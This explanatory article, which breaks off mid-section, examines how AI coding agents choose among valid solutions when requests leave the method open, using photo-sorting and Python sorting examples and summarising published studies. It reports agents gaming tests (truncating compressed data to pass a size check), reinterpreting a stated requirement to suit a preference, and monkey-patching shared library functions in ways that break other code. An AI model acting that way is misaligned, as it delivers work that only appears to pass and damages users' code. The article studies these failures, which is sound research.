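# How AI systems and people choose differently when a task specification leaves the method open

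## What does a request leave open, and is a different choice misalignment?

A person who gives an AI system a task usually states the result they want and leaves much of the method to the system. Several methods may satisfy the instruction equally well, and the system has to choose one. Its choice can reflect priorities the person does not share, so it may do what the person asked in a way they would have avoided. This problem is part of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. Most of the evidence comes from software, because anyone who can read code can see which method the system used.

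The request "Put the photos from our trip in order by date" specifies which photos to sort and that the result should be in chronological order. It leaves open whether the files get new names, whether they move into a folder for each day, whether the originals stay where they were, whether the date follows the camera's clock or local time, and what happens to a picture with no date. Few people would think to mention any of these choices, but most would notice if at least one of them wasn't what they wanted.

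### Terms

The *specification* is everything the person has said about the task, in the request and in any tests or documents supplied with it. A *valid solution* is a way of doing the task that satisfies every stated requirement. A *degree of freedom* is a choice the specification leaves open, so valid solutions can differ on it. In the photo request, file names and time zones are both degrees of freedom.

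A request is *underspecified* when it leaves open a choice the person cares about. Every request leaves some choices open, but people care about different ones, so the same sentence can be underspecified coming from one person and complete coming from another. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) distinguishes underspecification, which arises between a query and its context, from ambiguity, which is a property of language, as when a word has two meanings.

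A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb for choosing among valid solutions, such as "leave the original files alone" or "use little disk space". A *default* is what a system chooses when nothing in the specification or its surroundings decides the matter. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured defaults by having four AI systems add a feature to a small web application, in six cases where two implementations were equally acceptable. In one case, the program could return a task's identifier as the number 1 or as the text "1", and the hidden checks accepted both. In every case, all four systems favoured the same option when the project had no comparable code to imitate, but when all the comparable code used the other option, they followed it in 359 of 360 trials.

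The systems in that experiment were *coding agents*. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes a coding agent as a language model working in a loop. The model proposes a command or a file edit, the surrounding software (the *harness*) carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the turn is complete. Some coding agents ask a person to approve each action, and others run without any approval.

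A *test* is a small program that runs the code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. It checks only what its author thought to check. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a code base, which a maintainer reviews and merges or rejects. A change can pass all the tests and still fail the review, because reviewers also judge how the code is built, and they disagree with one another about that.

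### What a different choice costs

The following notation is this reference's own. Let V be the set of valid solutions to a request. The person attaches a value u(x) to each solution x in V, and the system behaves as if it attached a value w(x). The system's pick, s, is the solution with the highest w. The person's favourite, p, is the solution with the highest u. Then

loss = u(p) − u(s)

The loss cannot fall below zero, because nothing in V has a higher u than p. The system's values affect the loss only through the option it picks. The system's ranking of the options and the person's can therefore disagree almost everywhere and the loss will still be zero, as long as the person likes the system's pick as much as anything else in V.

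Suppose the system renames the photo files 001, 002 and so on, because numbered names sort correctly in any program. It could instead have made an album that shows the pictures in order without changing the files. The table gives invented values for three people who might have made the request.

| The person | u(album, files untouched) | u(files renamed) | Loss if the system renames |
|---|---|---|---|
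| has no further plans for the photos | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| finds numbered names ugly | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| has a half-finished photo book that finds each picture by its file name | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The request and the system's pick are the same in all three rows. The person with no plans is indifferent. The person who dislikes numbered names objects only as a matter of taste, but the owner of the photo book loses a good deal of work to a *side effect*, a change beyond the result they asked for. Both of them have a *heuristic mismatch*, which occurs when person and system rank the valid solutions differently, so that the system picks one the person would not have picked. Programmers face the same problem on a smaller scale when a function can either copy a list or overwrite it.

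Nobody observes u directly, and sometimes it may not exist. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes speakers who start talking before they have formed a determinate meaning, which time pressure and unfamiliar tasks make more likely. Usually the only sign comes afterwards, when the speaker revises heavily or cannot explain what they originally meant. Such a person may rank the options only after seeing one of them carried out. The loss is real at that point, but reading the request more carefully would not have revealed it.

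### Errors, gaming and misgeneralised goals

A plain error is a choice outside V. If the photos come back sorted by file size, the system has broken a stated requirement, and there is no need to discuss anyone's priorities.

Some errors do reflect priorities, though. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that consider an option that meets a requirement but then choose one that does not, for a reason they find acceptable. In the paper's main example, an agent extends cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. The new feature must handle input in which some fields fail to convert, and the task calls for a method that repairs the failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning those already converted.

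The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, as the task requires. That would have discarded the original error message of any field that stayed broken, and the agent preferred to keep those messages, though nobody had asked it to. It instead merged all the old and new input, which could overwrite the good fields, and in its reasoning called the result "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests. After Wang and Zhang's method prompted the agent to report the choice and check it against the task again, the agent found a version that kept the messages and left the good fields alone. Its preference was therefore compatible with the specification. The first attempt fell outside V because the agent was willing to reinterpret a requirement to suit that preference.

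Specification gaming differs from both error and mismatch in that the system satisfies the letter of the specification and misses the outcome it was for. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, a study that re-examines the successes reported on coding benchmarks, give a stark case. The official test checked that a compressed file was smaller than a baseline. The agent's code cut the compressed data off just below the baseline's length. The test passed, and what remained was no longer a readable compressed file. No user has a heuristic by which this is a good solution. In a heuristic mismatch the person does get the outcome, and the objection is to how the system got there. (The coding agent's trick satisfied the test and not the task description, so a full reading of the specification puts it outside V as well. Yao and colleagues accordingly count it as a failure.)

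In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) place specification gaming earlier, in how developers build a system. It occurs when the specification used in design is flawed, for instance when a reward function or the training data give the system incentives that conflict with its designers' wishes. They name one other source of misalignment, *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but produces unwanted behaviour in new situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the standard example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, so going to that place fitted the training as well as getting the coin did. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

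This resembles the photo case because training data can fit several goals, much as a request can fit several methods. Shah and colleagues call such a training specification underspecified. But the coin agent fails at its task, while the system that renames the photos succeeds. A mismatch can also occur without a faulty goal. A system that aimed only to please the owner of the photo book might still rename the files if nothing it could access showed that the book existed. So although a misgeneralised goal could cause a mismatch, finding a mismatch is poor evidence of such a goal.

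### Whether the word "misalignment" fits

The use of "misaligned" for code-writing models comes from OpenAI's 2021 work on Codex, a language model for Python. OpenAI's researchers called a system misaligned if people want it to do some task and it is able to but "chooses" not to, whereas a system that lacks the ability is incompetent.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" gives a testable definition of misalignment. A model is misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can tell which of the two the user wants. The researchers put three worked examples before each of 158 short programming problems. Codex wrote worse code after examples with subtle bugs than after correct ones. The gap grew with model size, and adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Codex could evidently write the better code, and the researchers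 assumed that a little more training would teach it to recognise the instruction, so they concluded that it was misaligned.

Any system that picks the wrong member of V could have picked the right one, since leaving files alone takes no skill. The short version of the criterion would therefore count every mismatch as misalignment. Under the long version, the answer depends almost entirely on the condition about telling situations apart, which here means whether the system could tell which kind of person it was working for. Perhaps it could if the photo book is in the next folder, but it could not if the book is on another computer, at least without asking.

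*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) approaches alignment from the perspective of user interface design. It distinguishes specification alignment, agreement on what the system should produce, from process alignment, agreement on how the system should produce it. In the paper's running example, a user asks an assistant to "Write a TODO app". The assistant works towards specification alignment when it replies that it will write the app in JavaScript and HTML and let users add and delete items, and towards process alignment when it describes the libraries and coding style it intends to use. Agreement on process can come before, during or after the work.

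On this scheme a heuristic mismatch is mostly a failure of process alignment, so it is a recognised kind of misalignment. The boundary between "what" and "how" is not sharp. The example counts the choice of JavaScript as "what" and the choice of libraries as "how", but someone who only wants to tick off chores would call both "how", and a programmer who inherits the code might well call both "what". Terry and colleagues also treat alignment as something two parties reach together, so a lack of it is a gap between them and need not be a fault in either.

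Other writers use "misalignment" more broadly. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* applies it to an agent that acts on a wrong assumption about an underspecified query. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses "goal misalignment" for any case where an agent meets the letter of a request but violates implicit safety constraints, ethical norms or the spirit of the instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. One example of misaligned goals in the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) is an assistant that hears "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. The document lists simple slips in carrying out a task separately, as execution errors.

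There are good reasons not to call a different choice misalignment. An AI system can't disobey a preference that nobody expressed. Competent people also choose differently. Three friends given the photo request would probably return three different arrangements, and no one would call two of them misaligned. Often the person has handed over the choice on purpose. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software from incomplete client requirements, instructs the coding agent to "choose a reasonable implementation" wherever the materials don't specify one. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise expects models to fill in the details of underspecified instructions on their own, while carefully controlling side effects in the world. Someone who delegates a decision and dislikes the result may have a fair complaint, but the system hasn't disobeyed them.

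Shah and colleagues also use "misalignment" more narrowly, to mean that a system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent. They define "knowingly" broadly, to cover any factor present in the system or its training that the system could in principle predict, but they exclude harm that depends on context the system never had. For example, if an AI system makes a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral and hasn't mentioned it, they class that as a mistake. The owner of the photo book is in much the same position as that user, because the book is on another computer. The definition also requires harm, so it excludes the case of the person who merely finds numbered names ugly.

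Using "misalignment" loosely can also lead people to overestimate the danger from AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the argument that misaligned systems would go on to disempower humanity. On a weak definition, it would not be surprising to find AI systems misaligned to some degree, but the argument needs misalignment in a much stronger sense. Renaming the photos is not a minor form of power-seeking, so even if we call it misalignment, it should not raise anyone's estimate of the risk of disempowerment.

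The objection is weakest where it assumes that the system could not know what the person did not say. People often leave things unsaid because they expect the listener to supply them, and the listener generally does. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) measured this with the roles reversed. An AI system sent alerts to people, and some of the alerts named a problem without its exact location. Someone going by the message alone would have chosen the right spot 29.0% of the time, but participants got it right with their first click 92.7% of the time. By the end of the trial they had resolved 95.3% of the incomplete alerts, against 97.9% of the complete ones, and their first correct click came about half a second sooner on the incomplete ones. These results show that an unstated detail can be nearly as clear as a stated one, but they don't justify careless requests, because the system left out the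 location only when it predicted that the listener's own knowledge would fill the gap.

### What a reader could have inferred

Yao and colleagues turn this into a rule for assigning blame. They need the rule because their method generates new tests for code that has already passed a benchmark, and a program that fails a new test may have broken a real requirement or may just have made a different choice from the benchmark's author. They separate explicit requirements, which the task description states, from implicit ones, which follow from the description combined with background knowledge. Task authors leave out what they expect any reader to supply, and this does no harm if the reader shares their background knowledge.

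A reader can therefore infer some of the author's implicit requirements but not others. A program that violates a requirement the reader could infer is at fault. If it lacks only behaviour that the reader had no way of knowing about, it is faithful to the description the agent saw, and Yao and colleagues attribute the defect to the description.

For the photo request, R might include "do not lose any pictures", while the photo book on another computer belongs to the remainder. Since V contains whatever meets the *stated* requirements, a choice in V can still violate R, and the system is to blame for that kind of mismatch. The Codex researchers' longer criterion gives the same answer, because the system could have told what the user wanted. So does the account by Shah and colleagues, provided the result is harmful. "Misalignment" in its weak sense seems a fair word for these cases. It is not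 a fair word for mismatches in the remainder, and the person who wrote the request is the one who can fix those.

Unsettled requirements are not rare, even in carefully written tasks. Yao and colleagues found at least one in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark whose authors wrote the task descriptions from scratch. In one task, agents had to add a flag showing whether a scrolling log was "following" its newest entries. The description did not settle what the flag should be when automatic scrolling was off. The task author's solution made it false, but all 30 audited programs made it true if the view was at the end. In another task, a monitor had to announce that a website had recovered after two successful checks in a row. The task author's code reset the count before making the announcement and so reported 0, while all seven audited programs reported 2. Either answer is coherent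 in each case, and one more sentence and an example in each description would have settled it.

It is hard to find out what a reader can infer, so Yao and colleagues use the AI models as the readers. A model "skips" a requirement if most of its otherwise successful programs for the task fail the new test. If more than half of the models skip an unstated requirement (four out of six, for example), they attribute the fault to the description; otherwise, they attribute it to the programs that failed. Counting by model prevents a model with many recorded runs from dominating the result.

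Yao and colleagues point out that when an agent skips a requirement, this does not prove the requirement was unclear. The agent may recognise what the author wanted and still leave it out, because training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for untested behaviour, and many harnesses include instructions to keep changes small. Different models may also misread a requirement in the same way.

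The results of Zhu and colleagues make that worry more serious, because their four agents shared a default in all six cases they tried. If models tend to lean the same way, every model could make a choice that most programmers would find obviously wrong, and the majority rule would then place the fault with the person who wrote the task. This method is least able to detect the mismatches that all systems share.

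It can also be unclear within a single task whether the person left something out or the system made an error. In the cattrs task, Wang and Zhang's agent dropped a requirement after reasoning about it. Yao and colleagues, using a slightly earlier version of the benchmark, include the same task among the 29 they list as underspecified. They don't list which sentences are underspecified, so the gap may well concern something other than the preserved fields. Asking human programmers what they would take for granted when reading the same descriptions would be a better test of what a reader can infer than a vote among models.

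## How can two correct programs reflect opposite priorities?

The photo request left many choices open at once. A short program can isolate one of them and show exactly what each option does. Suppose a shop's software holds a list of orders, and a programmer asks a coding agent for a function to "return these orders sorted by date". In the programming language Python, the agent could write this:

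```python
def by_date(orders):
    return sorted(orders, key=lambda order: order.date)
```

It could also write this:

```python
def by_date(orders):
    orders.sort(key=lambda order: order.date)
    return orders
```

The text after `key=` makes Python compare the orders by date. The first version, the copying version, builds a new list and leaves the caller's list (the one the rest of the program passed in) unchanged. The second, the in-place version, rearranges the caller's list and returns that same list. Overwriting existing data in place like this is called *mutation*.

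The programmer might check the function with a test like this one, in which Chen's order dates from 9 May, Adams's from 3 May and Baker's from 5 May:

```python
def test_by_date():
    orders = [chen, adams, baker]
    assert by_date(orders) == [adams, baker, chen]
```

Both versions pass, and testing more lists would not help, because the two return the same orders in the same sequence for any starting list. This is true even when orders share a date. *Sorting Techniques*, a guide by Dalke and Hettinger in the official Python documentation, explains that Python's sorts are stable, which means those orders keep their original sequence. A test can tell the versions apart by checking that `orders` still begins with Chen, but someone who thinks to add that check has already noticed the choice.

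### What the copy costs

A Python list doesn't contain the orders themselves. Reedy (2005), in *list implementation*, describes it as a sequence of references to objects, which the standard version of Python stores as an array of pointers. On a 64-bit computer each pointer takes 8 bytes, so for 10 million orders the new list takes

10,000,000 × 8 bytes = 80 MB

Sorting in place needs extra memory too. According to Python's description of its sorting algorithm, the algorithm finds stretches of the list that are already in order and merges them with their neighbours. To merge two stretches, it first copies the shorter one into temporary space. A list in random order will probably need temporary space for half its pointers, which is 40 MB here, while a list that is already in order needs none.

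Sorting by date needs more than that. In the copy of Python's source code kept by Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, a sort with a key first makes an array of pointers to all the keys, which takes another 80 MB. The merging space also doubles, from 40 MB to 80 MB, because each date has to move with its order. Both versions use all of this memory, since `sorted()` copies the list and then sorts the copy.

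| Memory for 10 million orders in random sequence | Copying version | In-place version |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's list | 80 MB | 80 MB |
| New list | 80 MB | none |
| Pointers to the dates, during the sort | 80 MB | 80 MB |
| Merging space, at most | 80 MB | 80 MB |
| Peak | 320 MB | 240 MB |
| After the sort, if the program keeps both lists | 160 MB | 80 MB |

So sorting in place reduces peak memory use by a quarter. The reduction is proportionally smaller once the orders themselves are included. If each order takes up 200 bytes (an invented figure), 10 million of them fill 2 GB. The copying version doesn't duplicate them, because both lists point to the same orders. Its total peak is then 2.32 GB, against 2.24 GB for the in-place version.

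Because the lists share their records, the copying version protects only the sequence of the original list. If other code takes Chen's order from the sorted list and changes the delivery address, the address also changes in the original list. A function that protected the records too would have to copy them, which would take another 2 GB. A programmer who says "do not alter the input" could mean either kind of protection.

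### What goes wrong when the list changes

Suppose the shop prints an address label for each order, then produces a report by date, then sticks the labels on the parcels:

```python
labels = [make_label(order) for order in orders]
report = by_date(orders)
for order, label in zip(orders, labels):
    attach(label, order)
```

The `zip` in the third line pairs the first order with the first label, the second with the second, and so on. This works with the copying version, but with the in-place version the second line rearranges the orders and not the labels.

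| Position | Label | Order, copying version | Order, in-place version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chen | Chen | Adams |
| 2 | Adams | Adams | Baker |
| 3 | Baker | Baker | Chen |

All three parcels go to the wrong address. Python raises no error, because the list still contains three valid orders and there are three labels. The report is also correct, so whoever asked for `by_date` has no reason to suspect it. If the orders had already been in date order, the labels would have matched, and the fault could stay hidden until an order came in out of sequence.

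Sorting the list in place also carries a less obvious risk, because Python temporarily empties a list while sorting it. This stops other code from interfering with the memory in use, but in a program that does several things at once, code that reads the orders at that moment may find none. The copying version empties only the new list, which no other code can access yet.

The copying version can also cause a silent mistake. A programmer who expects `by_date(orders)` to sort the existing list might ignore the returned value and keep using `orders`, which would still be in its original order.

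### Which version is better

Which version is better depends on how likely each kind of failure is and how much harm it would do. The copying version fails when memory can hold one list but not two, and the in-place version fails when other code relies on the original sequence. The probabilities and levels of harm below are illustrative.

Suppose first that the program will run on a small device. The programmer knows that the device will have between 2.2 and 2.6 GB of free memory, with every amount in that range equally likely. Both versions fail below 2.24 GB and both work above 2.32 GB, so the choice affects whether the program runs only if the free memory falls between those two amounts. The probability of that is 0.08 / 0.40, or 20%. In that range, the version that needs more memory would fail, and somebody would have to rewrite the function, at a cost of $500. Only one other piece of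 code uses the list, and there is a 1% chance that it relies on the sequence. If it does, changing the sequence would send parcels to the wrong addresses, at a cost of $5,000.

Now take a large shared code base that runs on a server with plenty of memory, where the chance of landing in that narrow range is 0.01%. Fifty other pieces of code use the list, and each has an independent 1% chance of relying on its sequence. The chance that at least one of them does is

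1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

| Expected cost | Small device | Large shared code base |
|---|---|---|
| Copying version | 20% × $500 = $100 | 0.01% × $500 = $0.05 |
| In-place version | 1% × $5,000 = $50 | 39.5% × $5,000 = $1,975 |

The in-place version is better on the small device, and the copying version is better in the shared code base. The first result would reverse if just three other pieces of code used the list on the small device, because the in-place version's expected cost would rise to about $149. The second would hold even if the copying version were certain to run out of memory on the server, since a $500 rewrite would still cost less than the in-place version's $1,975.

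A programmer who has spent years on small devices and one who maintains shared code could therefore each have good reasons for a rule of thumb that the other finds careless. But not every program reflects such reasoning. An agent that writes the in-place version may not have weighed memory against other concerns. It may only be following a default, as the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested did.

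### How programmers know which version they have

Python's designers provided both kinds of sort and made them look different. `sorted(orders)` reads like a description of what it returns, a new sorted list, while `orders.sort()` reads like a command and changes the original list. It returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", which Dalke and Hettinger say is there "to avoid confusion". They recommend `orders.sort()` when the programmer doesn't need the original list, because it is slightly more efficient.

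Much of Python follows the same convention. Peters (2001), in *A small suggestion for Python*, gives the general rule that methods which change an object in place return `None`, and lists other examples, such as the methods that append to or reverse a list. According to the Python FAQ, which a contributor who signed as /F quoted in the same discussion, `sort()` works in place because copying a list just to sort it would be wasteful where performance matters. It returns nothing to remind programmers that the old sequence is gone.

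The reminder works because the mistake shows up early. A programmer who writes `result = orders.sort()` gets `None`, and the program usually stops with an error as soon as it uses the result. Stuvel (2006) says in *Why list.sort() don't return the list reference instead of None?* that the effects of an unexpected in-place sort are much harder to track down than those of a function that returns `None`.

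The in-place version of `by_date` has no such reminder, because it changes the list and also returns it. Someone once suggested an option to make Python's `sort()` return the list too, while admitting that people might mistake the result for a copy. Python's creator, Van Rossum (2002), rejected the idea for that reason in *Sort() returning sorted list*. He added that anyone who wanted such a function could easily write it, and included one in his reply. The in-place `by_date` differs from his function only in that it sorts by date.

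The word "return" in the request makes the problem worse, because a function that followed the convention and returned `None` would not be a valid solution. An agent that sorts in place can satisfy the request only by leaving out the signal that would have warned other programmers.

The programmer can therefore fairly argue that the request did settle the matter. Someone who knows Python would expect a function that returns a list to leave its input unchanged, so copying may be an implicit requirement. But this argument depends on the language. JavaScript's traditional array sort changes the array and returns it, so a JavaScript programmer might find the in-place version ordinary.

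### What models write when nobody mentions mutation

Some programming languages leave less of this choice to the programmer than Python does. *Functional* languages treat a program as a set of functions that compute new values from old ones, while *imperative* programming treats it as a series of commands that change stored data. If a value can't change after it's created, a function can't disrupt another part of the program by altering data they share, and two parts running at the same time can't overwrite each other's work. A programmer can also understand a function without checking what else might have changed its data. Haskell is quite strict about preventing such changes. OCaml and Scala allow them, but their users generally discourage them.

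*Perish or Flourish* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 721 programming puzzles from LeetCode, a website where people practise for job interviews. The models were asked to solve each puzzle in Haskell, OCaml and Scala, with Java as an imperative comparison. The prompt asked for a correct program that passes all the tests and didn't mention style, so the models could choose their own.

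The researchers then searched the programs for keywords that suggest imperative habits and found them in 94% of GPT-5's Scala programs, 88% of its Haskell programs and 80% of its OCaml programs. The older models' shares were lower in Haskell and OCaml (53% and 57% for GPT-3.5), but GPT-3.5's share in Scala was also 94%.

Only some of these figures measure mutation. In Haskell, the search was for local definitions and heavy use of if-then-else, neither of which overwrites anything. The OCaml figure is more relevant because that search was for mutable references and assignments. In Scala, the search was for mutable variables and collections, and for explicit loops.

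The mutation in these programs was also often harmless to the caller. One of the paper's Scala examples counts certain stretches in a list of numbers. As it runs, it overwrites a running count and a set of recent numbers, but it created both itself and discards them at the end. The caller's list is immutable, so although the program departs from Scala's preferred style, it can't alter the caller's data. The benchmark is therefore evidence that models favour an imperative style, and much weaker evidence that they would overwrite someone else's data.

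The functional style can also use more time and memory. Lang and colleagues discuss an OCaml program that fills in a table of numbers. Their preferred, functional version builds the first row by adding one number at a time to the end of a list, and OCaml copies the existing list with each addition. The imperative version writes each number once into an array, so a person who cared mainly about speed or memory could reasonably prefer it.

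The researchers also ran automatic style checkers over the programs that passed every test, and counted a program as "clean" if the checkers reported no problems. GPT-5 solved more puzzles than GPT-4o in every language, but a smaller share of its correct programs were clean.

| Language | Correct, GPT-4o | Correct, GPT-5 | Clean among correct, GPT-4o | Clean among correct, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
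| Haskell | 27% | 42% | 46% | 45% |
| OCaml | 36% | 52% | 61% | 44% |
| Scala | 39% | 58% | 77% | 57% |
| Java | 44% | 61% | 63% | 51% |

Lang and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a model optimises for what earns it credit (here, passing tests) and neglects everything else. That reading calls for caution, because correctness and the clean share sometimes rise together. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, correctness rose in all four languages and the clean share rose in three of them. GPT-5's correct programs probably include solutions to harder puzzles, which tend to be longer and give a checker more to flag. The clean share also fell in Java, where mutation is normal, so a preference for mutation can't explain the whole drop. Many of the flagged issues were minor, such as redundant parentheses.

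A second experiment better shows whether the models could have written differently. The researchers gave GPT-5 its own programs back, told it that they had quality problems and weren't idiomatic, and asked for idiomatic functional style. In OCaml, the share of clean programs rose from 44% to 87%, and the number of correct programs rose from 376 to 396. The clean share rose less in Haskell (45% to 58%) and Scala (57% to 62%). So at least in OCaml, most of the untidy programs reflected GPT-5's default style rather than the limit of its ability.

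All three models come from OpenAI, and the researchers switched off GPT-5's reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before answering. A model that reasons might follow the conventions of the language without a reminder. Puzzles are also an unusual kind of programming. Each one is a self-contained function that nobody will maintain, and nothing else uses its data, so the main reason to avoid mutation doesn't apply.

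### Speed, memory and code that others can maintain

Real projects involve many priorities, and people disagree about which matter most. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 109 research papers on qualities of AI-written code other than correctness. Security was the most common subject, followed by efficiency and then maintainability, which is how easily other programmers can understand and change the code. In the study's workshops, professional software developers put maintainability and readability first.

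Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-Reasoner each try to fix 300 real bug reports from Python projects, then concentrated on the 17 that all three fixed. They gave each model its own working fix and asked it to improve one quality at a time: maintainability, security, speed or memory use. For every new fix that still worked, they measured the running time and peak memory use of the project's tests.

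When the researchers asked GPT-4o to make its fix for a bug in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, run faster, memory use rose from 20.57 MB to 177.27 MB. Other measurements for the same bug make it doubtful that the model was using more memory to save time, which would be the reverse of the sorting example.

| What the researchers asked for | GPT-4o: time | GPT-4o: memory | DeepSeek: time | DeepSeek: memory |
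|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fix | 5.64 s | 20.57 MB | 4.42 s | 28.74 MB |
| Maintainability | 3.65 s | 18.81 MB | 3.49 s | 18.82 MB |
| Speed | 3.65 s | 177.27 MB | 3.83 s | 18.96 MB |
| Less memory | 3.41 s | 18.84 MB | 3.67 s | 20.26 MB |

GPT-4o's fix was just as fast when the researchers asked for maintainability, and faster when they asked for less memory, so the additional 157 MB did not make it faster. DeepSeek's memory use fell when they asked it for speed. When asked for speed, GPT-4o produced working fixes for ten different bugs, and all ten fixes used between 168 and 223 MB. Ten separate trade-offs are unlikely to come out so similar, so something common to those runs, perhaps how the tests ran, seems a likelier cause than a preference for speed over memory.

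Two other Django bugs, for which Sun and colleagues compared the code itself, provide better evidence of a trade-off. The models' fixes made simple, direct changes and ran faster than the project developers' fixes. The developers had reused existing Django functions, which was slower but used less memory. Reuse also means that a later correction to the shared function applies everywhere it is used. The memory figures here have the same problem as the earlier ones, but the difference in how the two groups built their fixes doesn't depend on them.

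The same difference shows up in the size of the fixes. Over the 17 bugs, the developers added 2.65 lines on average, against 5.94 for Claude and 16.71 for GPT-4o, though DeepSeek added only 2.35. An automatic checker recommended between 414 and 423 maintainability improvements for each model's fixes, compared with 30 for the developers'. Most of these were about cyclic imports, where two files depend on each other. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models fix bugs without accounting for dependencies across the project.

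Almost all of that gap comes from one bug in xarray, a library for scientific data, so it is less impressive than it looks. That bug accounts for 386 of the 425 complaints about GPT-4o's fixes (including two more serious warnings). On the other 16 bugs, GPT-4o's fixes drew 39 complaints and DeepSeek's drew 30, which is about as many as the developers' fixes drew on all 17.

More recent models have some of the same habits when the request is for speed. *SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 498 tasks from nine widely used Python libraries. In each task, an agent had to speed up a slow piece of work by changing the library, without breaking the existing tests. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, which are newer than those in the other two studies but older than the leading models of late 2026.

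The models often added shortcuts, while the experts who had originally done the same tasks reduced the work the code had to do. In one task, a library was slow at comparing columns of data. The expert removed a slow conversion step, which made the comparison 20.5 times faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the older models, added a shortcut for columns with no missing values, which made it 2.3 times faster.

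Many of the shortcuts relied on data shared across the whole program. A common one was a cache, which stores earlier results for reuse, saving time but using memory. A shared cache carries the same risk as the sorting example. If two parts of a program receive the same stored list and one sorts it in place, the list changes for the other part too. The models also replaced functions in other libraries while the program was running, which is called monkey-patching. In one case, an agent sped up its task by replacing a basic function in numpy, a library for numerical work, but this broke unrelated code that used the function. That goes beyond a difference in priorities, because the agent was supposed to preserve existing behaviour.

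Lack of skill doesn't fully account for these choices. GPT-5.2's changes passed the tests and ran faster than the expert's in 52% of the tasks, and Claude 4.5 Opus's did so in 43%. Ma and colleagues judged the experts' changes easier to maintain because they were smaller and affected less of the surrounding code. They based this judgement on reading examples, and didn't measure memory use or count how many changes relied on caches or monkey-patching. The instructions also specified speed but not ease of maintenance, so a fast cache might satisfy some people who make such a request, while others would have to maintain it for years.

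## Why do AI systems choose differently from the people who instruct them?

Several things could explain why an agent adds a cache where an expert would have removed the slow step. The agent may have learned from code in which caches are common. Its training may have rewarded only speed and passing the tests. Its harness may include instructions to leave existing code alone. It may lack knowledge that the project's maintainers share, and it won't have to maintain the cache later. These explanations could all be true at once, but some have much better evidence than others.

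### Common patterns become defaults

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents and code. If programmers usually use a certain library in a given situation, the model learns to use it too, and does so by default when a request doesn't name a library. This may be why GPT-5 used imperative patterns in functional languages.

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) looked for such habits in eight models. They chose 525 Python tasks whose descriptions didn't name the libraries used in the benchmark's solutions. All eight models favoured the same three libraries: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. The models used NumPy in 192 of the 305 tasks whose benchmark solutions didn't.

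The prompt required an external library, which ruled out plain Python, although softer wordings gave similar results. Each model used 32 to 39 libraries, about as many as the 34 in the benchmark's solutions to the same tasks, though Twist and colleagues also see a lack of diversity in those numbers.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked models for the initial code of five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety. When the researchers asked the models to list the best languages for these projects, the top recommendation was the language the model had used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. The models could evidently name a more suitable language and still write Python.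 The models date from 2024 or earlier, though, and someone who asks for "initial code" may want a quick prototype, for which Python is a reasonable choice.

Even here, the link to training data is an inference, because AI companies rarely disclose what they train on. Python did not have the most contributors on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, until 2024. Twist and colleagues therefore suspect that the companies favoured Python when they selected data or in later training.

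Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, offer a theoretical reason why a model might learn a blunt habit instead of the finer rule that people follow. They draw on a result about Bayesian inference, a method of weighing explanations against data. After n examples, it compares two ways of fitting the data by a score, and favours the lower one:

score ≈ n × average error + complexity × log n

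Suppose the blunt habit is "use pandas" and the finer rule is "use pandas unless the table is too big for memory". In this invented example, the finer rule lowers the average error by 0.001 but adds 10 to the complexity. After 10,000 examples, it has gained 10 points on error and lost 92 on complexity, so the blunt habit scores better. After a million examples, it has gained 1,000 and lost 138, so the finer rule scores better. An exception that seldom matters in the data is therefore worth learning only after many examples. Real training only resembles Bayesian inference, so this result makes such habits plausible but doesn't show where any particular one came from.

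### What Claude Code picks when nobody names a tool

Amplifying, a company that sells benchmarks to makers of developer tools, has run several tests of what coding agents pick by default. In February 2026, for *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, open-ended prompts that named no product. The prompts covered 20 kinds of tool, with five wordings for each. Typical ones were "add user authentication" and "how do i deploy this?"

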